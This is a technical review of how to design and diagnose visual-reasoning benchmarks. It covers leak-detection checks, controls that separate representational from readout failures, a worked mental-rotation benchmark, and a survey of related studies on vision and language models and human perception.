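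A simpler classifier is quicker and shows where the cue is. Brown and colleagues used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on features such as the type of object in the question. In one benchmark that asks which of two objects is closer, books were the right answer 60 times out of 64, while a bookcase was never right in the 42 questions where it came up. For drawings like those in the SVRT, the classifier could use the number of black pixels, their spread, the length of the edges and the degree of symmetry. This would have revealed the leak in problem 8 immediately.

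This check can produce false alarms. If questions about the same room are in both the training and test parts, the classifier can learn facts about that room. Keeping each room's questions in the same part lowered the random forest's score on VSI-Bench from 43.0% to 38.8%. The features also must not depend on the answer to the question being tested. Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers in the test part and confirming that no feature changes.

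### Regenerating and repeating

When a program draws the items, the author can change the program. For problem 8, it could draw many images from both categories and keep only pairs, one image from each category, with nearly the same spread. The matched images might then differ in another way. For example, the large outline might be bigger when the small one is inside it. So the author has to retrain the classifier on the new images and repeat the process until the classifier scores at chance.

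Photographs and videos are harder to regenerate, so authors often delete items instead. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench using hand-written filters aimed at predictable answers. A model trained on similar questions dropped from 44.7% to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points, so the increase came from which questions were removed.

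However, the shorter test measures a different mix of skills, because the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Deleting questions can also create new patterns, and Brown and colleagues did not repeat their training check on the shorter test.

### Checklist

These checks apply to a test with two equally common answers. With 1,000 independent items, a system that guesses at random will usually score between 47% and 53%.

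| Check | Expected result | What a deviation means |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the same answer | 50% | The answers are unbalanced, so every score needs comparing with this one |
| Train simple classifiers of at least two kinds on summary statistics, and test them on new items | About 50% | The generator makes the classes differ, and the most useful features show how |
| Give a capable model only part of the input, without further training | About 50% | Above: the wording or general knowledge gives answers away. Far below: the scorer may be rejecting valid answers |
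| Train a model on the same part of the input, and test it on new items | About 50% | If only the trained model does well, the dataset has patterns that a model can learn |
| Replace the image or video with a blank one and allow "cannot tell" | "Cannot tell" every time | The model answers from expectation, so its correct answers on real items may not depend on the image |
| Run a deterministic blind system on exact collision pairs | Accuracy of 50% and a pair score of 0 | The two inputs are not identical in the form the system receives, or the system has another source of information |
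| Repeat all the checks after changing or deleting items | The same results as above | The repair has introduced a new cue or left an old one in place |

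## Testing whether the representation is the cause of failure

A low score can be hard to explain even when a test has no unintended cues. Suppose a language model is given the side lengths of two triangles and asked whether both point the same way. "Yes" and "no" are equally common, and the model scores 50%. Side lengths contain no information about direction, so the model could do no better than chance. But it may also have misunderstood the question, in which case it would fail even if it were given both directions. For a trained image encoder, there is usually no proof that the representation lacks the needed information, so it is also uncertain whether the representation caused the failure.

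Five controls help to separate the possible causes:

1. Supply the missing property. The author adds the sentence "The first triangle points up and the second points left", and the model still has to compare the two.
2. Change the encoding and keep the task. The model receives the corners' coordinates instead of the distances.
3. Train the model on the task, with the distances as input, and test it on new triangles.
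4. Probe the representation, by training a small classifier to read each triangle's direction from it.
5. Run a matched task that does not need the missing property, such as whether the two triangles are the same size.

The table gives the change in score that each cause predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Cause | Supply the property | Change the encoding | Train on the task | Probe | Matched task |
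|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind representation | Rises | Rises if the new encoding contains the property | No change | Chance | High score |
| Weak readout | Rises | Rises if the new form is easier to use | Rises if training can change the readout enough | Above chance | High score |
| Unfamiliar inputs | May rise | Rises if the new form is familiar | Rises | Above chance | Low score |
| Misread instruction | No change | No change | Rises | Above chance | Low score if the wording is similar |
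| Poor reasoning | No change | No change | May rise, but not on new rules | Above chance | Low score if it needs the same reasoning |

No single control is enough to identify the cause of a failure. Supplying the property raises the score both when the representation lacks it and when the model fails to extract it from the representation, so the benchmark's author also needs a probe or a training run to distinguish the two. Misreading the instruction and reasoning poorly produce nearly the same results, but rewording the question can fix only a misreading. A failure can also have several causes, and if the representation lacks the property, the other causes stay hidden until someone removes that one.

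The first control works only if the task still requires a step after the missing information is supplied. If the question were just which way one triangle points, supplying the direction would give away the answer.

### Describing each picture before solving the puzzle

Drawing the motion boundaries on SpookyBench's frames was one way to supply missing information. Another is to describe the pictures in words, as *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* did for three sets of puzzles. The first, Mini-ARC, is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. In Bongard-LOGO, one group of drawings shares a concept that another group lacks, and the solver has to sort new drawings into the two groups. In ACRE, six examples each show some objects and whether they make a board light up. The solver has to predict whether other combinations will light it, or answer that the examples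 don't provide enough information to tell.

A vision-language model first described each image separately, so no description could compare one example with another. A model then received the whole puzzle, with both the images and the descriptions. These are the success rates when the same model did both steps:

| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
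| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

LLaVA-1.5's gain on ACRE may only be a rise from below chance to chance. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing gets about 33% if the score counts questions separately.

A further test on ACRE is more informative. LLaVA-1.5 had a success rate of 82.5% when it reasoned from descriptions written by GPT-4o, compared with 93.0% for GPT-4o working from the images alone. Better descriptions therefore closed 60.5 points of the 71-point gap between the two models, although LLaVA-1.5 still had to work out which objects light the board.

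The researchers also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles and sorted the errors by cause:

| Puzzles in sample | Condition | Misread an image | Reasoned badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (50) | Images only | 39 | 5 |
| | With descriptions | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO (100) | Images only | 32 | 6 |
| | With descriptions | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE (50) | Images only | 32 | 6 |
| | With LLaVA-1.5's descriptions | 25 | 7 |
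| | With GPT-4o's descriptions | 0 | 9 |

This is the basis for the paper's statement that about 80% of failures were perceptual. With images only, 103 of 120 errors (86%) were perceptual. Including the errors that models made with their own descriptions lowers the share to 165 of 216 (76%).

These counts probably understate the reasoning errors. The researchers assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so when a model misread a picture and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the misreading. On Mini-ARC, descriptions removed 15 misreadings, but reasoning errors rose by eight. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o failed 13 of the 26 sampled Mini-ARC puzzles in which it had not misread anything. Misreading was the more common obstacle, but eliminating it would still have left many of these puzzles unsolved.

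### Could a description do part of the reasoning?

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* attributes the gains from descriptions solely to better perception, because a description of a single image can't reveal what the examples have in common. That doesn't quite follow. Suppose a grid has three red cells on a diagonal. One description lists their coordinates, and another says "a short red diagonal line starts in the top left corner". If the rule is to extend the line to the edge, the second description already includes the concept that makes the rule easy to find, even though it describes only one image.

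The prompts make this more likely, because they directed the describing model to features that people naturally notice, such as objects, colours and shapes, and the puzzles' rules are mostly about these features. Writing the descriptions also gives a model more text to work with before it answers. An author could test the first possibility by comparing descriptions that list every cell with descriptions that name objects. If the plain list helps as much, the gain came from reading the cells correctly. This objection applies less to the ACRE result, because ACRE's rules concern which objects are present, and a plain list of objects adds no other concept.

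*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) took more care to keep the rule out of the descriptions. For 209 picture puzzles, people checked that each description covered everything relevant without stating or hinting at the rule or the answer. Adding these descriptions raised accuracy by 10 to 42 points for LLaVA-1.6, 4 to 28 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2 to 6 for GPT-4o, depending on the type of puzzle. GPT-4o still missed 10–17% of the puzzles. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues note that part of the gain may come from working with text rather than from corrected perception. They also left out puzzles about rotation and three-dimensional shapes, because a text description would lose too much detail or risk revealing the transformation. This control is therefore hard to use on tasks that need orientation.

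They also asked five models to describe each puzzle and then solve it. Their percentages imply these numbers of correct answers:

| Model | After a correct description | After an incorrect description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 13 of 25 | 43 of 184 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 of 130 | 18 of 79 |
| GPT-4o | 175 of 193 | 2 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 163 of 179 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 156 of 177 | 28 of 32 |

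GPT-4o almost never solved a puzzle that it had described incorrectly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, were about as likely to solve a puzzle they had described incorrectly as one they had described correctly. These models may have used details that they left out of the description, or the automated judge may have rejected some adequate descriptions, so a mistake in a recent model's description is weak evidence that it misperceived the picture. Sorting errors by reading a model's written reasoning has the same weakness.

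### The same graph in different words

Changing the encoding can change a score substantially even when no information is missing. In *Talk like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) gave the language model PaLM 62B small graphs written as text and asked simple questions about them. They kept the graphs, questions and model the same and varied only the encoding. One encoding lists the links as pairs of numbers, another lists each node's neighbours, and others present the nodes as people and the links as friendships or joint publications.

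The gap between the best and worst encoding ranged from 4.8 to 61.8 points, depending on the question and the style of prompt:

| Question | Best encoding | Worst encoding |
|---|---|---|
| How many links does this node have? | 75.2% (neighbour lists) | 13.4% (social network) |
| Which nodes are linked to this one? | 53.8% (neighbour lists) | 4.0% (friendships) |
| Does the graph contain a cycle? | 82.0% (friendships) | 68.8% (neighbour lists) |
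| Are these two nodes linked? | 49.0% (*Game of Thrones* names) | 39.6% (neighbour lists) |
| How many links are there in total? | 15.0% (names from a TV series) | 10.2% (friendships) |

Only the prompt for the first question included worked examples. Neighbour lists help with the first two questions because they put everything the model needs in one place. The differences between encodings are less informative on the yes-or-no questions. Always answering "yes" to the question about cycles would score 82.0%, the same as the best encoding, and always answering "no" to the question about two nodes would score 54.0%, higher than any encoding.

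Each encoding states every link, so a reader could rebuild the graph from any of them, and the ceiling is 100% for all of them. An author who tested only the friendship encoding might have concluded from the 4.0% score that the representation lacked the necessary information. But the model could often answer the question from the neighbour lists, where the same facts were easier to find. PaLM 62B is an old model, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current models, but the comparison is a good design to copy.

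*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers on language models and specialised architectures, describes two related results. In a follow-up to *Talk like a Graph* by the same group, replacing the text with a trained graph encoder raised scores by up to 73 points. In another study, text-only models did better on mazes and maps written as text than vision-language models did on the same layouts shown as images.

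A test meant to change only the encoding can easily change other things by accident. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, presented ARC grids as pictures on a canvas and trained a standard vision network on ARC data alone. It solved 60.4% of the puzzles in ARC-1, the original version of the benchmark, far more than earlier methods trained from scratch. This shows that a picture is a workable encoding for many of the puzzles. But the network and its training differ from those of competing language models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had the same problem with OpenAI's o3. Its score on rotation puzzles made from realistic images rose from 40.2% to 91.8% when it could run code that crops and rotates images. They note that the tool also gave the model more computation, so the gain can't be attributed to image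 manipulation alone.

### Information that is present but unused

Probes, which test the representation without relying on the model's own answers, have produced some of the clearest evidence about CLIP. If a picture shows an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often prefers the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this on three sets of computer-generated scenes in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*. CLIP chose the right caption 50–56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It behaved like a "bag of words", a record of which words occur but not how they go together.

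The researchers then trained a linear classifier for each type of object to predict its colour or other attribute from CLIP's embedding of the whole image. No combination, such as a red cube, appeared in both the training and test images, so the classifiers couldn't succeed by memorising combinations. They were right 95–99% of the time on images and 99–100% on captions.

The right baseline for a classifier is the score it could get without knowing which colour belongs to which object, not the 12% from random guessing among eight colours. If an encoder recorded only that red and blue are present, a classifier could guess between the two and score about 50%. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained control encoders to record which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Classifiers on those encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for captions. CLIP scored 96% for images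 on one of the sets, well above the control, so its image code does contain the pairing of colours with objects. For captions, the margin over the control is smaller.

A second experiment supports the result for images. The classifier has to detect whether a picture of green spheres and red cubes also contains a red sphere. A red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so a bag of words would barely change. The classifiers stayed above 80% accuracy with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own matching stayed at chance.

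The failure therefore comes largely from how CLIP compares the two codes. Normally it scores an image code u against a caption code v by their dot product, u·v. Koishigarina and colleagues kept both encoders fixed and trained a single matrix A, so that the score became u·(Av). On new images, accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 50–58% to 94–97%. No matrix could have done this if the codes had lost the pairing. On one benchmark of real photographs, accuracy on captions with swapped words rose from 62% to 74%, while retraining all of CLIP gave 75%. The matrix slightly reduced accuracy at recognising single objects.

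Information can also go unused later, between the image encoder and a language model's answer. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied wrong answers to questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. Their probe found evidence of both the object and its correct attribute inside the model in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

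A probe can be wrong, so they also calculated a lower bound. Let m be the share of errors in which the evidence is really missing, and q the chance that the probe then finds nothing. The probe finds nothing in at least mq of all errors, so

m ≤ (share of errors in which the probe finds nothing) / q.

Nobody can observe q directly. Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object in each image, measured how often the probe found nothing, and assumed that q is at least as high. Suppose the probe finds nothing in 15% of the errors and in 60% of the noisy copies. Then m is at most 0.15/0.60 = 25%, so at least 75% of the errors happened although the evidence was there. The actual lower bounds on this share were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. If ordinary photographs contain misleading cues that the noise also removes, q is lower than assumed and the bound doesn't hold.

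They checked the diagnosis by increasing the model's attention to the part of the image containing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence and 12% of the others. The difference is in the predicted direction, but about three quarters of the errors that should have been fixable remained.

Several other studies found a similar gap. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that linear classifiers using features from two common image encoders could solve tasks that the full models failed, such as telling whether two circles overlap. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) asked models to copy out coloured grids and found that much more of the grid could be recovered from the image encoder than appeared in the models' answers. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), models were poor at judging the slant of a textured surface, yet a linear probe accounted for 98.8%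 of the variation in one measure of slant.

A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the representation may contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can't read, like the difference between adjacent and diagonal pixels on the two-by-two grid. Only a collision pair proves that the information is absent. A successful probe shows that a classifier trained to read the property can do so, but the model's own readout may not be able to.

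Training the model itself on the task helps to settle whether its representation caused the failure. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), vision-language models match familiar, nameable things across images much better than shapes with no name, even when their representations contain the necessary detail. After training on the task, the models also improved on kinds of shape they had not trained on. Training could not have produced this improvement if the representation had lacked the necessary detail, so the original failure was at least partly a learned habit of relying on names. *Anchored, Not Graded* likewise found that models judged slant reasonably well after training on that task.

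### A five-arm experiment

Most of these studies used only some of the controls. Rezaee proposes an experiment that combines several in order to compare language models with networks designed around a known structure. It rests on a distinction between four abilities that are easy to confuse. Take the rule that the order of a list doesn't affect its total:

- Describing the structure means being able to state the rule.
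- Preserving it means that the representation still contains what the task needs, in this case every number.
- Computing it means that the answer really stays the same when someone shuffles the list.
- Learning it means acquiring that behaviour from a realistic amount of data and computation.

A model can preserve a structure, compute it or explain it without being able to do the other two. For example, it may correctly explain that order is irrelevant and still change its answer when the input is shuffled. A probe tests whether the representation preserves the structure and shuffling the input tests whether the model computes it, but asking the model to explain the rule tests neither.

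The experiment has five arms, which for the list 7, 2, 5 might look like this:

| Arm | What the system receives |
|---|---|
| Specialised network | The numbers, in a design whose output cannot depend on their order |
| Plain text | "7, 2, 5" |
| Text with the rule | "7, 2, 5. The order does not matter." |
| Text with demonstrations | Solved examples, without the rule, then "7, 2, 5" |
| Lossless canonical text | "2, 5, 7", a standard form that is the same for every ordering |

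The canonical arm is meant to show how well the language model could do if the text were the only problem. If the model matches the specialised network in this arm, it can do the task and the plain text was limiting its performance. If it still lags, the cause is probably how the model processes the text.

The tasks would include ones where order doesn't matter, combining functions, comparing neighbouring items and collecting information from a node's neighbours in a graph. A program would generate new functions for every run, so that a model couldn't have seen them in training, and some versions would use meaningless names to keep general knowledge from helping. The main measure is the largest change in the output f when a reordering π leaves the correct answer the same:

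max over π of |f(x) − f(π(x))|.

Rezaee would also record the resources each prediction uses and increase the complexity of the structure step by step. The hypothesis is that the specialised network's advantage grows with complexity, so a flat or irregular gap would count against it. Nobody has yet run the full experiment.

The design has some weaknesses. A model that answers "12" to every list has a violation of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. In the canonical arm, every ordering produces the same text, so any deterministic model has a violation of zero. Sorting the list also does some of the model's work. And since "7, 2, 5" already contains all three numbers, a better score with "2, 5, 7" would not show that the plain text had lost any information.

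Rezaee's reading of the graph results has the same problem. The review cites the swings of up to 61.8 points as a failure to preserve structure, but the encodings that Fatemi and colleagues compared all contain the same links, so by the review's own definitions the swings show a failure to compute. The experiment would be more informative with a sixth arm in which the same language model trains on the plain text before the test. If its errors disappeared on new functions, neither the text nor the model's architecture could have caused the original errors.

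## A worked case: recognising a shape after it has been turned

This section applies all the steps so far to one small benchmark. Each item shows two flat shapes, and the question is whether the second is a rotated copy of the first or of the first's mirror image. Fifty shapes, eight angles (0° to 315° in steps of 45°) and two possible answers give 50 × 8 × 2 = 800 items.

A good example is an L made of four squares, with three in a column and the fourth to the right of the bottom one. Its mirror image is a J. Rotating the L on the page never turns it into a J.

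### Choosing the shapes and the first picture

The set must exclude shapes with mirror symmetry, such as a T or a heart, because the mirror image is the same shape and both answers would be right. An S has no mirror symmetry, so the question has one right answer, but it looks the same after a half turn. An S at 225° is therefore identical to an S at 45°, and an angle that the author meant to keep out of training would not be new. The letters b, d, p and q are also a bad choice, because in many typefaces they are turned or mirrored copies of one another, and people and models can already name them. No shape in the set should be the mirror image of another.

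If the first picture always showed the L and never the J, a system could ignore it and learn that an L in the second picture means "rotated" and a J means "mirror image". For each shape, the program should therefore use the mirror image as the first picture at four of the eight angles, chosen at random. A blind baseline that receives only the second picture should then score about 50%.

### Why distances score exactly 50%

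Suppose a system receives only the distances between the corners of each shape. The test has two items for each shape and angle, one for each answer. The two items share a first picture, and their second pictures are mirror images of each other. Neither rotation nor reflection changes the distances, so the two items are a collision pair. The 400 pairs cover the whole test, so c = 1 and the ceiling, 1 − c/2, is 50%. A deterministic readout scores exactly 400 out of 800, with a pair score of 0.

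Two small programming choices would break this proof. One is to include distances between the corners of the two shapes. A full table of distances determines the whole picture, except for whether it has been shifted, turned or mirrored as a whole. Mirroring the whole picture flips both shapes and doesn't change the answer, so a readout could compute the answer from the table. The other is to list each shape's sides in clockwise order. A triangle with sides 3, 4, 5 in clockwise order has a mirror image with sides 3, 5, 4, and a readout can learn the difference.

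Coordinates do contain the answer. Let (a, b) and (c, d) be the positions of two corners of a triangle relative to the third, and calculate

D = ad − bc.

Rotation leaves D unchanged and reflection reverses its sign. The triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3) has D = 12, and its mirror image, with corners at (0, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 3), has D = −12. If the corners come in matching order, a solver can pass the test without turning either shape, by answering "rotated" whenever D has the same sign for both.

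### Why pixel templates fail at new angles

No two items with different answers have the same pixels, so the ceiling for pixels is 100%. A short program would reach that ceiling by turning the first shape in steps of 45° and checking at each step whether it matches the second.

A template learner works differently. It stores the training pictures and gives a new picture the label of the stored one that it overlaps most. Suppose it has stored an upright L and an upright J on a grid of three by three squares, with the long arm in the middle column. These are the overlaps for a turned L:

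| Picture | Squares shared with the L | Squares shared with the J | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, quarter turn clockwise | 1 | 2 | J (wrong) |
| L, half turn | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| L, quarter turn anticlockwise | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The results for a turned J are the mirror image of those for a turned L. If the learner breaks ties at random, it gets a third of the turned pictures right on average, which is worse than guessing. The pixels still contain all the information about the shape, so storing the L and the J at every angle would solve the problem.

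The choice of held-out angles decides how demanding the test is. If the training set contains 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, every test angle is only 45° from a familiar one. It is better to hold out a block, and some of the shapes as well:

| | 315°, 0° and 45° | 90° to 270° |
|---|---|---|
| 40 shapes | 240 items for training | 400 items: familiar shapes at new angles |
| 10 shapes | 60 items: new shapes at familiar angles | 100 items: new shapes at new angles |

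A learner that handles new shapes at familiar angles but fails on familiar shapes at new angles has learned to compare shapes but does not generalise to new angles. This result supports a claim about that learner and its training set, and it bears on inductive bias. The 50% score from distances is due to a limit of the representation, so it is not evidence about inductive bias.

### Early tests of invariance

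In *Comparing State-of-the-Art Visual Features on Invariant Object Recognition Tasks*, Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues placed computer-drawn cars and planes on random photographs. They varied the objects' position and size, and rotated them both in the picture plane and in depth. They compared five leading sets of image features with two simple baselines: raw pixels and a rough model of the first stage of visual processing in the brain.

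On a popular collection of photographs, all five sets of features beat raw pixels and scored about the same. On the controlled images, most did no better than the simple brain model, some did worse than raw pixels, and only one clearly beat both baselines. One set did very well on an empty background and badly on natural ones. The average scores on ordinary photographs did not show these differences. But the training and test images came from the same range of angles, so the experiment measured tolerance to familiar amounts of rotation, not generalisation to new ones.

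### Can convolutional networks learn "same"?

The turned-shape test requires comparing two shapes, which has proved difficult for neural networks by itself. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine small convolutional networks on each problem of the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, with a million images per problem. The networks did well on most problems about where shapes are, but much worse on problems about whether shapes are the same.

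Because different problems use different drawings, Kim and colleagues then trained networks on two tasks with the same images. Each image contained two small square patterns of black and white cells. The networks always learned whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other. In more than half of the runs with images over 60 pixels wide, they failed to learn whether the patterns were identical. Larger patterns did not cause such failures. Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learned filters that subtract one region from another, which would require a new filter for every arrangement of the two patterns.

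The difficulty disappeared when each pattern went through its own copy of the network. Anyone designing a turned-shape test therefore has to decide whether to present the two shapes in one picture or two, because with a single picture the system must also separate them.

Problem 21, with its moved, resized and rotated copies, is the closest to the turned-shape test. In problem 1 the copy has only moved. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, collected the results of several groups, some of them read off published graphs:

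| Network | Training images | Problem 1 | Problem 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks (Kim and colleagues) | 1,000,000 | 62% | 59% |
| CorNet-S, a design inspired by the brain | 400,000 | 100% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 59% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 88% | 70% |
| ResNet-50 | 28,000 | 100% | 99% |

ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and CorNet-S had already trained on more than a million photographs, while the small networks had no prior training. Stabinger and colleagues also list 83% for people on problem 21. That figure matches the average if the 13 people who learned the rule are counted as 100% right and the seven who failed as 50%, so it is not a measured accuracy.

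The ResNet-50 results come from *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). ResNet-50 passes information in one direction only, so its success shows that these problems do not strictly require feedback mechanisms such as attention and working memory, which Kim and colleagues had argued were probably necessary for judging "same". Funke and colleagues also object to drawing strong conclusions from the poor results with 1,000 images, because adults have a lifetime of visual experience that the network lacks.

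A score of 99% on problem 21 can overstate a network's ability. When the program needs two different shapes, it draws the second outline at random, so the two rarely look alike. Stabinger and colleagues point out that matching a few rough features, such as the number of sharp corners, may be enough to tell them apart. This shortcut fails in the turned-shape test because the wrong answer is a mirror image, which has the same corners, lengths and area.

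Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, tested whether convolutional networks had learned "same" in general or only for one style of drawing. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) summarises their results: networks trained on problem 1 tended to classify shapes that resembled the training shapes, such as polygons, correctly, but not lines and arrows. In Nautilus' *Same or Different?*, Puebla says convolutional networks are very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. In the same article, Funke agrees that the networks did not generalise, but warns against concluding that such networks cannot learn the concept.

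Later evidence supports Funke's caution. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) took networks of the kind Kim and colleagues had used and trained them on ten types of shape. With ordinary training, the networks stayed close to 50% accuracy on almost every type. The researchers then applied meta-learning to the same images, which searches for starting weights that let a network learn each task after a little practice. The deepest network, with six convolutional layers, became almost perfect. When one type of shape was missing from training, it still scored about 95% on seven of the ten types. It did worse on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes, but its worst result, on lines, was still above chance.

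The architecture and images were the same, so the training method made the difference. The test was probably easier than Puebla and Bowers' in one respect, because a meta-trained network first adjusts to four to ten labelled examples. An author who reports that "convolutional networks" fail on turned shapes should therefore name the training method as well as the architecture.

### Do people turn the shape in their heads?

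In Shepard and Metzler's 1971 experiment, the time people took to recognise that two block figures were the same grew in proportion to the angle between the figures' orientations. According to the review in Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, the estimated speed was about 60° per second, so a half turn adds about three seconds. Turning a figure in depth took no longer than turning it in the picture plane. The natural explanation is that people imagine the figure rotating.

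Angles are well defined only for matching pairs, because flipping an L from left to right and then turning it by 90° gives the same picture as flipping it across a diagonal without turning it. Anyone plotting response time against angle should therefore leave out the mirror-image items, as Khazoum and colleagues did.

The strongest evidence that people rotate imagined shapes gradually comes from a 1976 experiment by Lynn Cooper. Participants imagined a shape turning at a steady speed, and a test shape appeared partway through. They answered quickly if it appeared at the angle their imagined shape should have reached. Otherwise, they took longer the further the test shape was from that angle.

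Khazoum and colleagues' own experiment suggests that people can also jump to a new orientation instead of rotating a figure steadily. In virtual reality, the 15 people whose data the researchers kept compared block figures whose orientations differed by 0°, 60°, 120° or 180°, and were right 91% of the time. In another condition, they could turn one figure with a thumbstick, and accuracy rose to 95%. The figure disappeared while it turned, so they could not watch for a match. They made about one turn per trial, averaging 73°, and typically stopped within 45° of the right position. Some answers at large angles were also too fast for a steady rotation.

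Khazoum and colleagues built a model based on these findings. One network turns a picture into a three-dimensional representation that the model can rotate. A second describes the figure as a path from cube to cube, such as "up, up, left, back". A third compares two such descriptions and either answers or chooses a rotation to try. The model reproduced people's accuracy and response times, and removing any part made it worse. But the researchers had seen the thumbstick data when they chose the parts, so matching those data is weaker support for the model than matching other groups' experiments. They also say that people may not use this exact code.

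### Passing the test without rotating anything

For flat shapes, a path description makes rotation unnecessary. If you follow the long arm to the corner, you turn left on an L and right on a J, whatever the angle of the shape. Words can therefore replace rotation for some shapes, although *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) argues that mental rotation is a strict test of visual reasoning because words are a poor substitute for it. A benchmark author can check for this strategy by adding corners. Each corner makes the description longer, whereas Cooper and Podgorny found in 1976 that the time people took to rotate flat polygons did not depend on the polygons' complexity.

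Simple recognition is another possible shortcut. Aubret and Triesch (2025), in *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models*, trained a network to give similar codes to different views of an object, using about 219,000 videos of objects seen from changing angles. They then simulated a common infant test in which a baby watches a block figure turn through part of a circle, then sees either the same figure or its mirror image turn through the rest. Longer looking at the mirror image is supposed to show mental rotation.

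The model only matched new views to the closest old ones. This was enough to tell the figures apart in the versions of the test usually given to infants, where the new angles come close to the old ones. Comparing raw pixels gave a similar pattern of results. Success on the infant test is therefore weak evidence of mental rotation.

With two single views, as in the adult test, the method worked only up to a difference of about 50°. At larger angles, the model tended to rate the mirror image as more similar than the original, just as the turned L overlaps more with the J. This kind of recognition can't explain how adults pass the test, though Aubret and Triesch used only five figures.

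Their model's preference for the right figure also fell almost in a straight line as the angle grew, with a correlation of −0.96, even though the model never rotates anything. A preference score isn't a response time, but the result shows that a model can do worse at larger angles without rotating shapes as people do.

### What large vision models encode

Mason and colleagues make a comparison of this sort. They note that the classifiers they trained on image encoders' codes became less accurate as the rotation grew harder, which parallels the pattern in people's response times. They used 20,000 pairs of pictures for each kind of object.

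One set of pairs closely resembles the 800-item benchmark. It uses short strings of characters that the program rotated and, half the time, also flipped. Some strings used an invented alphabet, which prevents a system from relying on known letters. All the encoders had the necessary information in their earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3 still had it in the last layer.

Block figures turned freely in three dimensions were much harder. Of the 12 encoders in the main comparison, only the largest version of DINOv3 showed any ability to solve them, and only around layers 18 and 19. The paper's title, *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, therefore claims more than this result supports. The classifiers were also trained and tested on the same range of angles. Their success shows that the codes contain the answer, but testing whether the solution carries over to new angles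 would require holding out a block of them.

### Judging which way up a photograph is

Vision-language models have had trouble with an apparently easier question. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, turned photographs anticlockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asked models which it was. Here the rotation is the answer, so the system has to preserve orientation, and it also has to know which way up people and furniture usually are. These are the scores on a set of 50 photographs, without step-by-step reasoning:

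| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Average of 90° and 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% | 50% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% | 43% |

The human scores are slightly inflated because the researchers discarded photographs that at least two of the three human judges got wrong. The gap is still large, and nearly all of the best model's errors were on sideways pictures. A system that noticed a picture was sideways and then guessed the direction would average near 50%. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o only about the direction of a quarter turn, it answered "counter-clockwise" for 507 of 600 pictures and was right 48% of the time.

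Mirror symmetry offers one possible explanation. Turning a photograph a quarter turn to the left and then flipping it from left to right gives the same result as flipping it first and then turning it a quarter turn to the right. Flipped photographs usually look natural, so an encoder that gave a picture and its flipped copy the same code could distinguish upright from upside down but not a left turn from a right turn. Its accuracy could reach only about 75%. Designers often train image encoders on flipped copies, which encourages this invariance but doesn't guarantee it. DINOv3 was trained on flipped pictures, yet Mason and colleagues' classifiers could still detect mirroring from its codes. Niu and colleagues leave open whether the encoder loses the direction of the turn or the language model fails to use it.

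Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs did not solve the problem. The model then recognised upside-down pictures about 80% of the time, but on sideways pictures, accuracy at 270° fell whenever accuracy at 90° rose, and the angle with the higher accuracy kept switching as training went on.

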